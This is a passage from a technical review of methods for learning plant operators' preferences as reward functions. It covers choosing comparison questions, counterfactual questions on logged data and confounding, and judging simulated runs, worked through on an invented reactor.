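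In that test, the scripted rule used a cost function of the same mathematical form as the one the researchers were fitting. They then switched to a rule that favoured whichever run settled sooner, which a function of that form could not express exactly. With this rule, accuracy levelled off at 94 to 95%, even with 1,000 comparisons. Collecting more comparisons will not fix a reward formula that leaves out something operators care about.

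El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, looked for ways to use fewer comparisons. They scored each candidate pair of runs by multiplying its uncertainty by its variety, which was how much the pair differed from earlier pairs plus how much its two runs differed from each other. The second term kept pairs of near-identical runs from scoring well. A controller trained on 20 random comparisons and 20 chosen by this score settled about as fast as one trained on all 300 comparisons.

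The saving was a little smaller than it looks, because in each round the researchers fitted two cost functions and kept the one whose controller did better in simulation. They acknowledge that a real operator would have to make that extra judgement in every round, based on new runs that are not in any log.

They also paired only runs that began in the same state, because a run that starts on target will look better than one that starts far away, however skilfully the second is controlled. A shift that inherits a clean reactor and good feed has the same advantage. Exact matches will be rare in a plant log, so an engineer would have to accept close ones and choose from fewer pairs.

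### Questions that cannot change the policy

A reward that predicts operators' answers better does not always lead to a better policy. When Shin and colleagues chose questions by information gain on the medium maze, the learned reward predicted answers for unseen pairs with 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for questions chosen by disagreement and 69% for random questions. Yet the resulting policy scored 71.0, about the same as with random questions and well below the 86.4 for disagreement. Krupa and colleagues had a similar result when their scripted rule favoured quick settling. After 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 91% of answers correctly, compared with 83% for random weights, but its controller typically took 16 steps to settle instead of 10.

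One likely reason is that questions about the reward in general include some about situations that no good policy would enter. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two lead to a dead end and have very uncertain rewards, while the other two lead somewhere valuable and have known rewards. Software that looks for the most uncertain rewards will ask people to compare the dead-end actions, although the best policy takes neither. On the reactor, the networks' predictions might differ on whether 50 off-specification minutes with few valve moves is worse than 40 with many. Operators could answer that, but no sensible policy would aim for either.

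OPRIDE, the method that paper introduces, therefore looks for questions that bear on which policy is best. It fits two reward models and trains a value function for each. A value function estimates the total future reward that a good policy could earn from a given point. If V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions, OPRIDE asks about the episodes A and B that maximise

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

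Suppose V₁ rates episode A at 50 and episode B at 40, while V₂ rates A at 42 and B at 47. A is 10 higher than B under V₁ and 5 lower under V₂, so the pair scores 15. If V₂ instead rated both episodes 8 lower than V₁, the pair would correctly score zero, because a comparison cannot reveal a difference that applies equally to both episodes.

The accompanying proof covers a stricter version. It keeps only the policies that could still be best given the answers so far, then looks for two whose order depends on which plausible reward is used. An answer helps rule out one of the candidates.

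Yang and colleagues tested the selection rule on simulated robot-arm tasks with ten questions each. The three versions in this table differ only in which questions they choose. All of them train the policy the same way, including discounting future rewards more heavily where the value estimates are uncertain.

| Task | Random questions | Reward disagreement | OPRIDE's value differences |
|---|---|---|---|
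| Pick from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Close a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep an object | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Choosing questions by reward disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that it wastes questions when there are only ten. OPRIDE's advantage was very large on the peg-insertion and sweeping tasks but negligible on the button-pressing task.

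The researchers also compared complete methods on ten robot-arm tasks. OPRIDE averaged 65.3, the method of Shin and colleagues averaged 30.4, and the second-best method, Information Directed Reward Learning (2021), averaged 57.0. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, the averages were 56.8, 27.1 and 52.8, respectively.

Asking more questions helped, but with diminishing returns. On a hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50.3 after 10 questions, 75.9 after 20 and 79.9 after 100. On a disassembly task, it reached only 38.3 even after 100 questions.

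Most of these answers came from a program, but 15 people with gaming experience also judged clips of Atari games, answering 50 questions per game. On Breakout, OPRIDE scored 257 and the next-best method scored 154.

The robot-arm logs were much more varied than a plant log. Each held 1,000 runs, and 950 of them came from a policy that chose a random action 80% of the time. A plant log mostly shows competent people keeping conditions steady, so it contains fewer pairs of episodes that differ in ways that matter.

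### Learning how the plant behaves before asking

Another way to save questions is to get more out of the log before anyone answers. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, start with the unlabelled log and learn what tends to follow each action. This helps because the total future reward Q can be split into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′).

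Here r(s′) is the reward in a later state s′. M is the expected number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with later visits counting for less. Only r depends on what operators want. On the reactor, M might show that raising the heat at 172 °C leads to several hours near 178 °C, whether or not operators want that.

A complete table of M would be enormous, so the software compresses each state into a list of numbers. It represents the operators' aims by a second list, z, of the same length, and a state earns a high reward if its list is close to z. The software then uses the comparisons to find only z, typically a few hundred numbers, instead of all the settings of a large neural network. While the compressed states stay fixed, the search for z cannot get stuck on a second-best answer. A final stage adjusts the compression and z together.

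Yang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task. On a simulated two-legged walker, their method averaged 763 out of a possible 1,000, while the method of Shin and colleagues averaged 254. Without the final adjustment, Yang and colleagues' method averaged 533. On a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

At one comparison a minute, even 200 would take an operator more than three hours, and 2,000 would take about 33 hours. OPRIDE used only ten comparisons, but on different tasks, so these counts do not show which method needs fewer.

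The advantage was also less consistent when people supplied the answers. On one set of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, the new method scored 89.0 and a rival method scored 75.1, but on another set the new method scored 70.2 and the rival 76.3. The researchers attribute the second result to having too little data for the first stage.

This approach seems to suit plants, which have years of unlabelled records and little operator time, but their logs may cover too narrow a range of states. The logs for the walking robots came from a program designed to seek out unfamiliar states, which plants avoid on purpose. In a test with a moving point, the method scored 927 when the goal was in the top left corner and 6 when it was in the bottom right, where the log had few visits.

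### Above 185 °C

Replaying the log is safe, but no recorded pair can show what operators think of conditions above 185 °C. R and R′ differ only above that temperature, so the information gain and the disagreement between them are both exactly zero for all 38 million pairs. Software that follows either rule would stop once R and R′ were the only candidates left, even though operators could still teach it more.

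OPRIDE would not solve this problem. Its value estimates might differ between R and R′ if they included future hours at 190 °C, but the answer to any recorded pair would still have the same probability under both. The robot's circuit does not show a solution either, because the policy only had to join parts that were all in the log, while the reactor's log contains nothing above 185 °C.

Thin data cause problems too. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far OPRIDE's policy can fall short of the best one. When all the questions come from the log, the limit includes an extra term that grows roughly with

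√(C / N),

where N is the size of the log. C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the log does. The number of questions does not appear in this term, so asking more of them cannot reduce it.

If the best policy would spend half its time between 180 and 185 °C, where the log has 2% of its hours, C is at least 25. The extra term is then at least five times as large as it would be if the log matched the best policy. If the best policy would run at 190 °C, where the log has no hours, C is infinite and the proof gives no guarantee.

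## What do "what if" questions about recorded moments add?

"What if" questions can cover actions that nobody took, unlike comparisons of recorded episodes. The term refers to two procedures. In the first, a statistical model estimates what each available action would have led to, and software infers the reward from the option the operator chose. In the second, someone shows an operator a recorded moment and asks what a different action would have done, or which action they would have preferred. Researchers have tested the statistical procedure mainly in medicine. Few have studied the conversational one, and the closest industrial study did not fit a reward to the answers.

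### Rewards built from predicted outcomes

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, introduced counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning to describe how doctors weigh the effects of treatments. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its predicted outcomes:

R(h, a) = w₁ E[Y₁(a) | h] + w₂ E[Y₂(a) | h] + …

Here h is the history of all readings and actions up to that moment. Y₁(a) and Y₂(a) are the next values of the outcomes that matter, such as tumour size and side effects, if the doctor takes action a. E is an average, and the weights w are unknown. A model fitted to the records estimates the counterfactual outcomes, which are the outcomes of actions the doctor did not take.

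Suppose the model predicts that raising the heat in the invented reactor at a recorded moment would have added half a tonne of product and four off-specification minutes, but the operator left the heat alone. If only these two outcomes mattered, avoiding those four minutes must have mattered more to the operator than gaining half a tonne, which is more than 0.125 tonnes per minute. If the operator accepted a similar trade at another moment, that choice would set an upper limit on the tonnes per minute.

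Actions also affect later hours, so the software finds the weights with the usual inverse reinforcement learning loop, comparing the total outcomes of each computed policy with the recorded totals. The loop needs no new trials because the outcome model predicts each next step. The full history matters because doctors, like operators, respond to trends as well as the latest reading.

Bica and colleagues first tested this on simulated patients, whose treatment shrank a tumour but worsened side effects. A simulated doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects produced 10,000 recorded trajectories. Over ten runs, the method recovered these weights more accurately than the alternatives. An alternative with an ordinary prediction model also got the balance between the weights right, but its weights varied much more from run to run. Another alternative, which ignored the history,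 got the balance wrong.

They then used the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The method put the most weight on temperature, followed by white blood cell count, which fits medical guidelines. The learned policy matched the clinicians' actions 83.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best model-based rival. This is medical evidence, and nobody knows the clinicians' true weights. Since different rewards can explain the same actions, the match is weaker evidence about the reward than the simulated test. The method keeps the weights fixed over time, whereas Dow's planners cared about different things early and late in a plan.

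### Which "what if" questions can a log answer?

Estimates of counterfactual outcomes rest on three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the result recorded after an action is the result the model assigns to that action. In practice, a log entry has to refer to the same action every time. An entry such as "open valve to 60%" breaks this assumption if the valve sometimes sticks at 40%. An engineer can often fix the problem by using the measured flow instead of the command.

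The next assumption is that every action had a non-zero chance in every situation:

Pr(A = a | h) > 0 for every action a and history h.

The simulated doctor met this condition because the researchers made its choices partly random, but plants often don't meet it. If an automatic controller opens the coolant valve whenever the reactor passes 178 °C, the log has no cases above 178 °C with the valve closed. If a procedure requires a 30-minute hold, the log has no shorter holds. The model will still produce an estimate for these missing cases, but only by extrapolating from other situations.

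Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, developed a way to evaluate new policies using logs from partly or entirely deterministic ones. They proved that the estimates approach the true value as the log grows, and applied the method to coupons on an online platform. But they treated each coupon as a separate decision, while one action on a plant changes the situation for the next. Manual overrides can show the results of some actions the controller would not have taken, but operators usually override a controller for a reason, which may not be in the log.

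The third assumption is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and its result. For example, if doctors treat patients whose tumours have been growing, a model can adjust for that growth when estimating the treatment's effect, but only if the log records it.

### A vibrating pump

Suppose operators raise the cooling when they hear a pump vibrate, but the log does not record the vibration. The log contains 100 hours with raised cooling and 100 hours without. These figures are invented:

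| | Cooling raised | Cooling not raised |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with vibration | 80 | 20 |
| Hours without vibration | 20 | 80 |
| Shutdown risk with vibration | 30% | 50% |
| Shutdown risk without vibration | 5% | 10% |
| Shutdowns with vibration | 24 | 10 |
| Shutdowns without vibration | 1 | 8 |
| All shutdowns | 25 in 100 hours | 18 in 100 hours |

Raising the cooling lowers the risk of a shutdown whether or not the pump vibrates. But in the log, shutdowns occur in 25% of hours with raised cooling and 18% of hours without it. Cooling looks harmful because operators mostly raise it when the plant is already in trouble.

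An analyst who knew about the vibration could correct for this. The pump vibrated in half of the 200 hours, so each kind of hour should count for half:

- cooling raised: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%
- cooling not raised: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

A policy based on the uncorrected figures would never raise the cooling, so shutdowns would increase from the logged rate of 21.5% of hours to 30%.

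The inferred reward goes wrong too. Let s be the cost of a shutdown and c the cost of raising the cooling, both in tonnes of product. Operators raise the cooling in 80% of hours with vibration, which means a lead of 1.39 under the logistic formula. They raise it in 20% of the other hours, a lead of −1.39. Cooling lowers the risk by 20 percentage points with vibration and by 5 points without, so

0.20s − c = 1.39 and 0.05s − c = −1.39.

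The solution is s = 18.5 and c = 2.3. These are the operators' true costs in this example.

An analyst who does not know about the vibration sees operators raise the cooling half the time, a lead of zero. Cooling also appears to add 7 points to the risk, so the equation becomes

−0.07s − c = 0.

If the analyst knows from energy bills that c is 2.3, the estimate of s is −33. This would suggest that operators value a shutdown as much as 33 tonnes of product, which any engineer would recognise as nonsense. If the analyst instead fixes s at its true value of 18.5, the estimate of c is −1.3, as if operators liked cooling for its own sake. This is also wrong, but it is much easier to believe because it looks like ordinary caution.

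Similar problems occur in learning from drivers. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the car in front slows down, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars. If the data omit the slowing, inverse reinforcement learning can fail to match the driver's performance. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) warns that copying a driver from drone footage can fail when the footage does not show the front car's tail light, even if the driver behaves optimally.

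### Making up for missing information

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates unrecorded influences that the expert could see from those the expert could not. Operators could tell an analyst how the pump sounded, but not about a slow drift in cooling-water temperature that nobody noticed.

Other recorded signals can sometimes stand in for the missing one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows how to use such proxies to recover the reward if past and present readings carry enough information about the hidden state. The pump's motor current might be a good proxy for vibration, but only if it changes reliably when the pump vibrates.

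Another option is an instrumental variable, which influences the action but affects the result only through that action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a program might wrongly infer that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so an analyst can use them to isolate the effect of price.

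An electricity tariff might serve the same purpose for the reactor. Suppose operators raise the cooling in 60% of cheap hours and 40% of expensive ones, and shutdowns occur in 20.25% of cheap hours and 22.75% of expensive ones. Raising the cooling 20 points more often goes with 2.5 points fewer shutdowns, so raising it every hour instead of never should lower the risk by 12.5 points. That equals the difference between 30% and 17.5%, and the calculation did not use the vibration. However, it assumes that vibration is equally common in cheap and expensive hours, and that the tariff changes the use of cooling equally with and without vibration. It would also fail if the plant cut its feed during expensive hours, because the tariff would then affect shutdowns in a second way.

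### Replaying one recorded hour

Even a correct average does not show what would have happened in a particular hour. Suppose the pump vibrated, nobody raised the cooling, and the reactor shut down. Suppose also that of 100 hours with the same vibration, 50 would end in a shutdown without extra cooling and 30 with it. If cooling never causes a shutdown, those 30 are among the 50, and cooling would prevent the other 20. The chance that it would have prevented this shutdown is therefore 20 in 50, or 40%. But cooling might instead prevent all 50 shutdowns and cause 30 in the other hours. The averages would be the same, but the chance that cooling would have prevented this shutdown would be 100%.

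*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) studies "what if" questions about recorded episodes using a structural causal model, which treats each result as a fixed function of the situation, the action and some unseen chance factors. To replay an episode, the software works out which chance factors are consistent with what happened, keeps them, changes the action and recalculates the result.

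Oberst and Sontag showed that several such models can fit the same data and still give different replays. They therefore added the rule that a result may change only to one that the new action makes relatively more likely. This rule is plausible, but it can't be tested with any data. For the reactor, it means that if cooling helps on average, it never causes a shutdown, so the answer is 40%.

One study used "what if" replays to find simulated sepsis patients for whom a new treatment policy would supposedly have done much better than the recorded one. Reviewing those cases exposed dangerous assumptions in the policy, which a standard evaluation had overrated. An engineer could likewise use replays to choose which recorded moments to discuss with an operator.

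### Asking the operator

The closest industrial work is *Operator Decision Making in the Minerals Industry* (Horberry, Cooke and colleagues, 2011). They interviewed operators of mining vehicles about ten incidents and finished with "what if" questions. One driver had hit an overhead chute with the truck's tray raised. The interview revealed that sun glare, which the earlier incident report had not mentioned, might have obscured the warning display. The driver had also been chatting to an electrician, and the truck had been moving too slowly to trigger an alarm. Similar questions about the reactor could reveal the vibrating pump.

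The researchers also observed 20 control-room operators at copper and gold plants for about 100 hours and interviewed most of them. After large rocks overloaded a grinding mill, they used trend graphs from that period to help operators remember what had happened. This is very close to asking about a recorded moment, but the aim was to improve displays and alarms, so they did not fit a reward. Only six operators used trend graphs to analyse the mill in their own work, so graphs alone may be a poor way to present a recorded moment. Another practical problem was that some of the mining interviewees would not consider alternatives, saying "that would never happen".

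Medical researchers have worked out how to use such answers in calculations, although mostly to evaluate policies under a known reward. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed asking clinicians what would have happened under a different treatment. They found that simply adding the answers as new cases can distort the result. Suppose two situations are equally common, and one is worth 1 and the other 0 whatever anyone does, so the average is 0.5. If an expert answers a question about only the situation worth 1, the data will contain it twice, and the average will rise to two-thirds. Their method avoids this by dividing each recorded moment's original weight between the real result and the answers.

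On simulated sepsis patients, adding answers to "what if" questions reduced the typical error from 0.113 to 0.013. But a program supplied these answers, without errors. They gave the total future reward if a new policy took over after the changed action, which Tang and Wiens admit may be impossible for clinicians to predict. When the answers were instead based on the usual treatment continuing, the error was 0.070, or 0.028 after a statistical correction.

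People's answers will also contain mistakes. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, found that using flawed answers can be worse than using none. Their safest method uses the answers only to help predict rewards, and corrects the predictions with real results:

estimate = predicted reward of the new policy + ρ × (recorded reward − predicted reward of the recorded action).

Here ρ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the logged policy's probability of taking it. Averaged over the log, the correction cancels errors in the answers, provided that ρ is known and the logged policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take. It can't correct an operator's mistake about running the reactor at 190 °C, because the log has no hours at that temperature, and the operator's answers are most needed where such data are missing.

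*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of clinicians to predict patients' potassium and sodium levels after different doses. The predictions helped most when the new policy was very different from the recorded one, and adding more predictions eventually stopped helping. These treatments have well-established guidelines and fairly predictable effects. A language model would probably need a reactor's own documents and data to make equally useful predictions about it.

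People can also say what would change their minds. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025), 44 students and university employees chose flight paths around bad weather in invented cases. For 20 cases, they also picked a second-best option and changed one factor to make it the better choice.

A small change of this kind shows where two options are about equally good. Recall the hour with 10 tonnes, 5 off-specification minutes and 5 valve moves, which operators usually prefer to one with 12 tonnes, 20 off-specification minutes and 10 valve moves. Suppose an operator says the two would be equally good if the second had only 12.5 off-specification minutes. With a weight of 0.1 on valve moves, the unknown weight w must satisfy

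10 − 5w − 0.5 = 12 − 12.5w − 1,

so w = 0.2. One precise answer gives the weight directly, while an ordinary comparison only makes some weights more plausible.

The altered flight cases did not improve predictions on average. Models trained with these cases predicted 63.6% of choices, compared with 67.5% for models trained only on ordinary cases from the same participants, a difference that could be due to chance. The altered cases were more useful when participants made smaller changes, so an interviewer should ask an operator for the smallest change that would alter the decision.

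An interviewer could ask about a moment when the reactor was at 184 °C and what would have happened at 190 °C, where the rewards R and R′ differ. The operator might mention a standing instruction, which would explain why the log stops at 185 °C. If the operator gives a preference instead, its meaning depends on what they think would happen. Suppose they expect the 14 tonnes that the plant model predicted, but would still prefer an ordinary good hour. If R and R′ were equally plausible before, this answer makes R′ 95% likely. If the operator expects only 10 tonnes, the same preference makes R′ just 58% likely, because staying below 185 °C would then be sensible under either reward. The interviewer should therefore ask what the operator expects before asking what they prefer.

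## What can operators teach by judging simulated runs?

Operators can judge simulated runs to teach software what they think of conditions the plant has never been in. This can also take fewer comparisons than judging recorded episodes. In a simulator of sepsis patients, 225 comparisons of simulated runs were enough to train a good policy, while a method that used recorded episodes needed 642. But none of the evidence comes from plants, and an error in the plant model can mislead both the software and the operator.

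On the invented reactor, questions about recorded hours cannot separate R from R′, but a question about a simulated run can, without anyone having to heat the reactor. When an operator compares the simulated 14-tonne hour at 190 °C with an ordinary good hour, the chance of preferring the hot hour is 95% under R and 12% under R′, as before. This question has an information gain of about 0.6 bits. If R and R′ start out equally likely, one answer in favour of the hot hour raises the probability of R to 89%, and a second independent one raises it to 98%.

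A simulated run gives all operators the same result to judge, whereas operators who answer a "what if" question may each imagine a different one.

### Four kinds of invented behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, the method that much of this work builds on. ReQueST uses a model of the system, normally fitted to stored data, to generate short simulated runs. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label carries a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats with new runs until the person is satisfied with what the networks have learned.

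The software looks for four kinds of run:

- runs on which the networks disagree most, such as an hour at 190 °C;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal that the networks have learned something wrong;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that are rare in ordinary data;
- runs that differ most from those the person has already labelled.

Judging the runs with the highest predicted reward exposed a mistake in a test where a dot had to reach a goal on a square map. In the early examples, the good positions were above and to the right of the neutral ones, so the networks predicted that positions further in that direction, beyond the goal, would also be good. The software proposed going there, the move was labelled "neutral", and the networks' mistake was corrected before any policy acted on it. A reward learned from the reactor's log could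 similarly imply that hotter is always better, but an operator who saw the resulting run at 250 °C would reject it at once.

The most useful kind of run depended on the task. Removing the uncertain runs hurt most on the map, while removing the runs with the lowest predicted reward hurt most in a car-racing game. Without those low-reward runs, the car seldom left the road, so the networks had few examples of unsafe driving.

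### Realistic or informative?

The most informative run may be one that could never happen. ReQueST handles this by choosing the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) measures how useful the run would be by one of the four standards above. p(τ) is the probability, according to the fitted model, of the run's starting state and of each change of state that follows. The number λ sets how much realism counts. Here are three candidate runs for the reactor, with invented figures:

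| Simulated run | J | log p | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour at 175 °C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Gradual heating to 190 °C | 0.6 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Jump from 175 to 250 °C in one minute | 0.9 | −12 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −11.1 |

Only the middle setting of λ produces a useful question for the operator. At λ = 0, the software shows the operator an impossible jump, and at λ = 1 it shows an ordinary hour, from which the software learns nothing.

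On the map, which also had a trap, the dot started in the corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, in the final test. The reward learned by ReQueST correctly classified every unsafe position, and the dot never entered the trap. Two rival methods could get feedback only on positions that the dot had reached during training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their policies failed 75% of the time.

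That result does not carry over easily to a plant. A program answered the questions, and the researchers wrote the rules of movement into the model instead of learning them from data. Each question showed a single step, with λ = 0, so the dot could jump anywhere on the map. In reality it could move at most a hundredth of the map's width per step, so a question that obeyed the rules could never have shown the trap. Reddy and colleagues deliberately set up the task this way to check that unrealistic questions can help. The result is good evidence for asking about distant states, but the equivalent question on the reactor would be the jump to 250 °C.

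In the racing game, unrealistic questions gave worse results. The invented runs were incomprehensible even when λ was high, so the researchers started each run from a recorded state. The best results came when every later state also had to follow the model's predictions. The researchers label this setting λ = ∞, but it works as a rule instead of a weight, and the software still picks the most useful of the runs that follow the model.

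This is probably the better guide for plants. A run that is consistent with the plant model can still reach 190 °C by starting from a recorded moment at 184 °C and adding heat, because p(τ) does not penalise unusual actions. But the racing model learned from random driving, which covers far more situations than cautious operation does. ReQueST also did no better than the other methods on the map when the final test started from the same corner as training, because its advantage there came from preparing for unfamiliar conditions.

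Even a run that follows the model can be impossible if the model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a simulated maze in which one route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the valid route takes seven. A person asked which run is better may choose the shorter one, and the learned reward will then encourage the policy to exploit the simulator's error. The paper therefore proposes asking people which run is more realistic and using their answers to correct the simulator. People can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but it would be much harder to see on a trend graph that a reactor is making slightly more product than its feed allows.

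### Human answers in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. A program had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. First, 20 contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and their recordings were used to train a simulator. Contractors then spent ten hours judging short simulated clips by drawing a curve for each one that showed how good each moment was, with low values near the edge. The 700 clips included 200 that the software had generated to have very high or very low predicted reward.

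The resulting policy collected two of the three apples on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but its program fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid falls. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were due to mistakes contractors made while exploring.

Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, and the policy was about as safe as before. People could mark the edge as dangerous without seeing a fall. This is encouraging for plants, whose logs should contain few accidents. However, the contractors were told to explore everywhere, including near the edge, and operators are told to do the opposite.

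Some dangers also give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is almost no intermediate state between a safe cup and a broken one. People also have to recognise a danger before they can mark it. The Texas City crews might well have approved a simulated start-up with an overfull tower, unless the simulation ran long enough to show what followed.

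The form of the answers made a large difference. With only "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" labels, the program barely collected one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it collecting any. The curves gave it information about every moment. Performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, whereas the simulator kept improving with more recordings. A plant already has years of recordings, although they are less varied than the contractors'.

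### Asking only about policies that could be best

ReQueST can spend questions on runs that no sensible policy would produce. Pace and colleagues avoid this with a method called Sim-OPRL, which asks operators to compare runs from policies that might turn out to be the best. It works as follows:

1. Fit five plant models to different random samples of the log. Where their predictions differ, the plant's response is uncertain.
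2. Fit five reward models to the answers collected so far, again using different samples.
3. For each reward model Rᵢ, find the policy that earns the highest total of Rᵢ(s, a) − k u(s, a) in simulation. Here u(s, a) is the largest disagreement between the plant models, and k sets how much it counts.
4. Simulate ten runs of each policy. Among runs from different policies, find the pair A and B for which the reward models disagree most about the probability that an operator would prefer A.
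5. Ask an operator which of the two is better, then return to step 2.

This procedure considers any policy that would be best under some plausible reward, so it is optimistic about rewards. It also subtracts a penalty wherever the plant models disagree, which makes it pessimistic about the plant. Without the penalty, it would waste questions on runs whose predicted results are unreliable.

Suppose R and R′ are the two plausible rewards for the reactor, and the penalty at 190 °C is 1 point an hour. An ordinary good hour scores 10.6. An hour at 190 °C scores more than that under R (13.6 − 1 = 12.6) but less under R′ (8.6 − 1 = 7.6). The policy for R therefore heats the reactor to 190 °C, while the policy for R′ stays below 185 °C. The software shows an operator a run from each policy, and the operator's answer will usually distinguish R from R′.

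If the penalty is 4 points, the hot hour scores only 9.6 under R, so both policies now stay below 185 °C and the software never asks the operators about 190 °C. The plant models could easily disagree by 4 points, because the log has no hour above 185 °C. Leaving out the question makes sense if the only aim is a policy that can run safely tomorrow, but it leaves open what the operators want. An engineer who needs to know what they want should ask about 190 °C anyway, and treat the answer as evidence about their preferences, not as permission to heat the reactor.

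Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to train a policy within 20 points of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six experiments. The last column is for a method that could also try new actions in the task itself, which a plant would not allow.

| Task | Most uncertain pairs of recorded episodes | Sim-OPRL's simulated runs | New trials allowed |
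|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Two-legged runner | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated runs required fewer comparisons on all five tasks, but the reduction was only about a quarter to a third on three of them. The largest reduction came from a problem the researchers designed themselves, where every recorded episode passed through the same undesirable state, so comparing two episodes revealed little about how bad that state was. The simulator could produce a run that avoided the state, which could then be compared directly with one that didn't. Plant logs probably have similar gaps. If every recorded start-up includes a 30-minute hold, comparing recorded start-ups can't show what operators think of the hold, but a plant model can simulate a start-up without it.

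The sepsis result matters more in practice. At one comparison a minute, 642 comparisons would take nearly eleven hours and 225 would take less than four. However, a program answered every comparison using the true reward, and the log held 10,000 episodes of nearly optimal treatment with some random actions mixed in. Sim-OPRL's performance also depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

Pace and colleagues also point out that with simulated runs, experts don't need to see real patients' records. Plants might benefit too, since operators may criticise a simulated shift more freely than one a colleague ran.

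### Letting people create the runs

Generating useful runs in software can take a lot of computing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person produce the runs instead. They fitted a simulator to 600 recorded episodes of a racing game, and the person drove in it for about five minutes, deliberately including some bad driving. ReQueST's software took about 242 minutes to generate its runs for the same task. The person's runs were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's. Policies trained on the person's runs drove somewhat better, but with only ten trials each, the difference could be due to chance.

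Operators could do this on a plant model. The participants in the formaldehyde study ran a simulated plant, so the idea is practical. An experienced operator would also know which situations are worth creating, such as a start-up with a sticking valve. But people tend to create the situations they already think about, so I expect the software's invented runs to remain useful for finding situations they overlook.

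Kazantzidis and colleagues also recorded why a person preferred a clip. The person first said whether each clip in a pair was safe, and chose the better one only if both were. The software set the target probability of preferring a clip to 1 if it was the only safe one, and to 0.75 if both were safe and the person chose it. Safety therefore outweighs speed in the learned reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in reward of about 1.1, while a target of 1 pushes the difference up without limit.

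After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car slowed down for bends and rarely left the road, but it covered less of the track than a car trained on plain comparisons. An operator at a plant could likewise reject a run because it set off a high-level alarm, and that reason would count for more than a small difference in output.

Two people were given the same 600 questions, and both skipped 172 of them. Some of the skipped questions had ambiguous clips, and others had clips with simulator glitches. Engineers planning a session with operators should expect them to skip some questions for the same reasons.

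### Changing the scenario

Two rewards can recommend the same actions in today's conditions but different actions in others. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the scenario as well as the run. It samples several plausible sets of reward weights, computes the best run for each, and finds the pair of runs with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different scenarios and shows a person the best pair overall. On a plant, the software might simulate the same shift with dirtier feed or warmer cooling water.

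They tested this with 25 participants, who answered six questions for each method and task. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. This table gives the typical correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| How the software made the runs | Coffee | Delivery |
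|---|---|---|
| Best runs for different plausible rewards, in chosen scenarios | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random runs in random scenarios | 0.75 | 0.57 |
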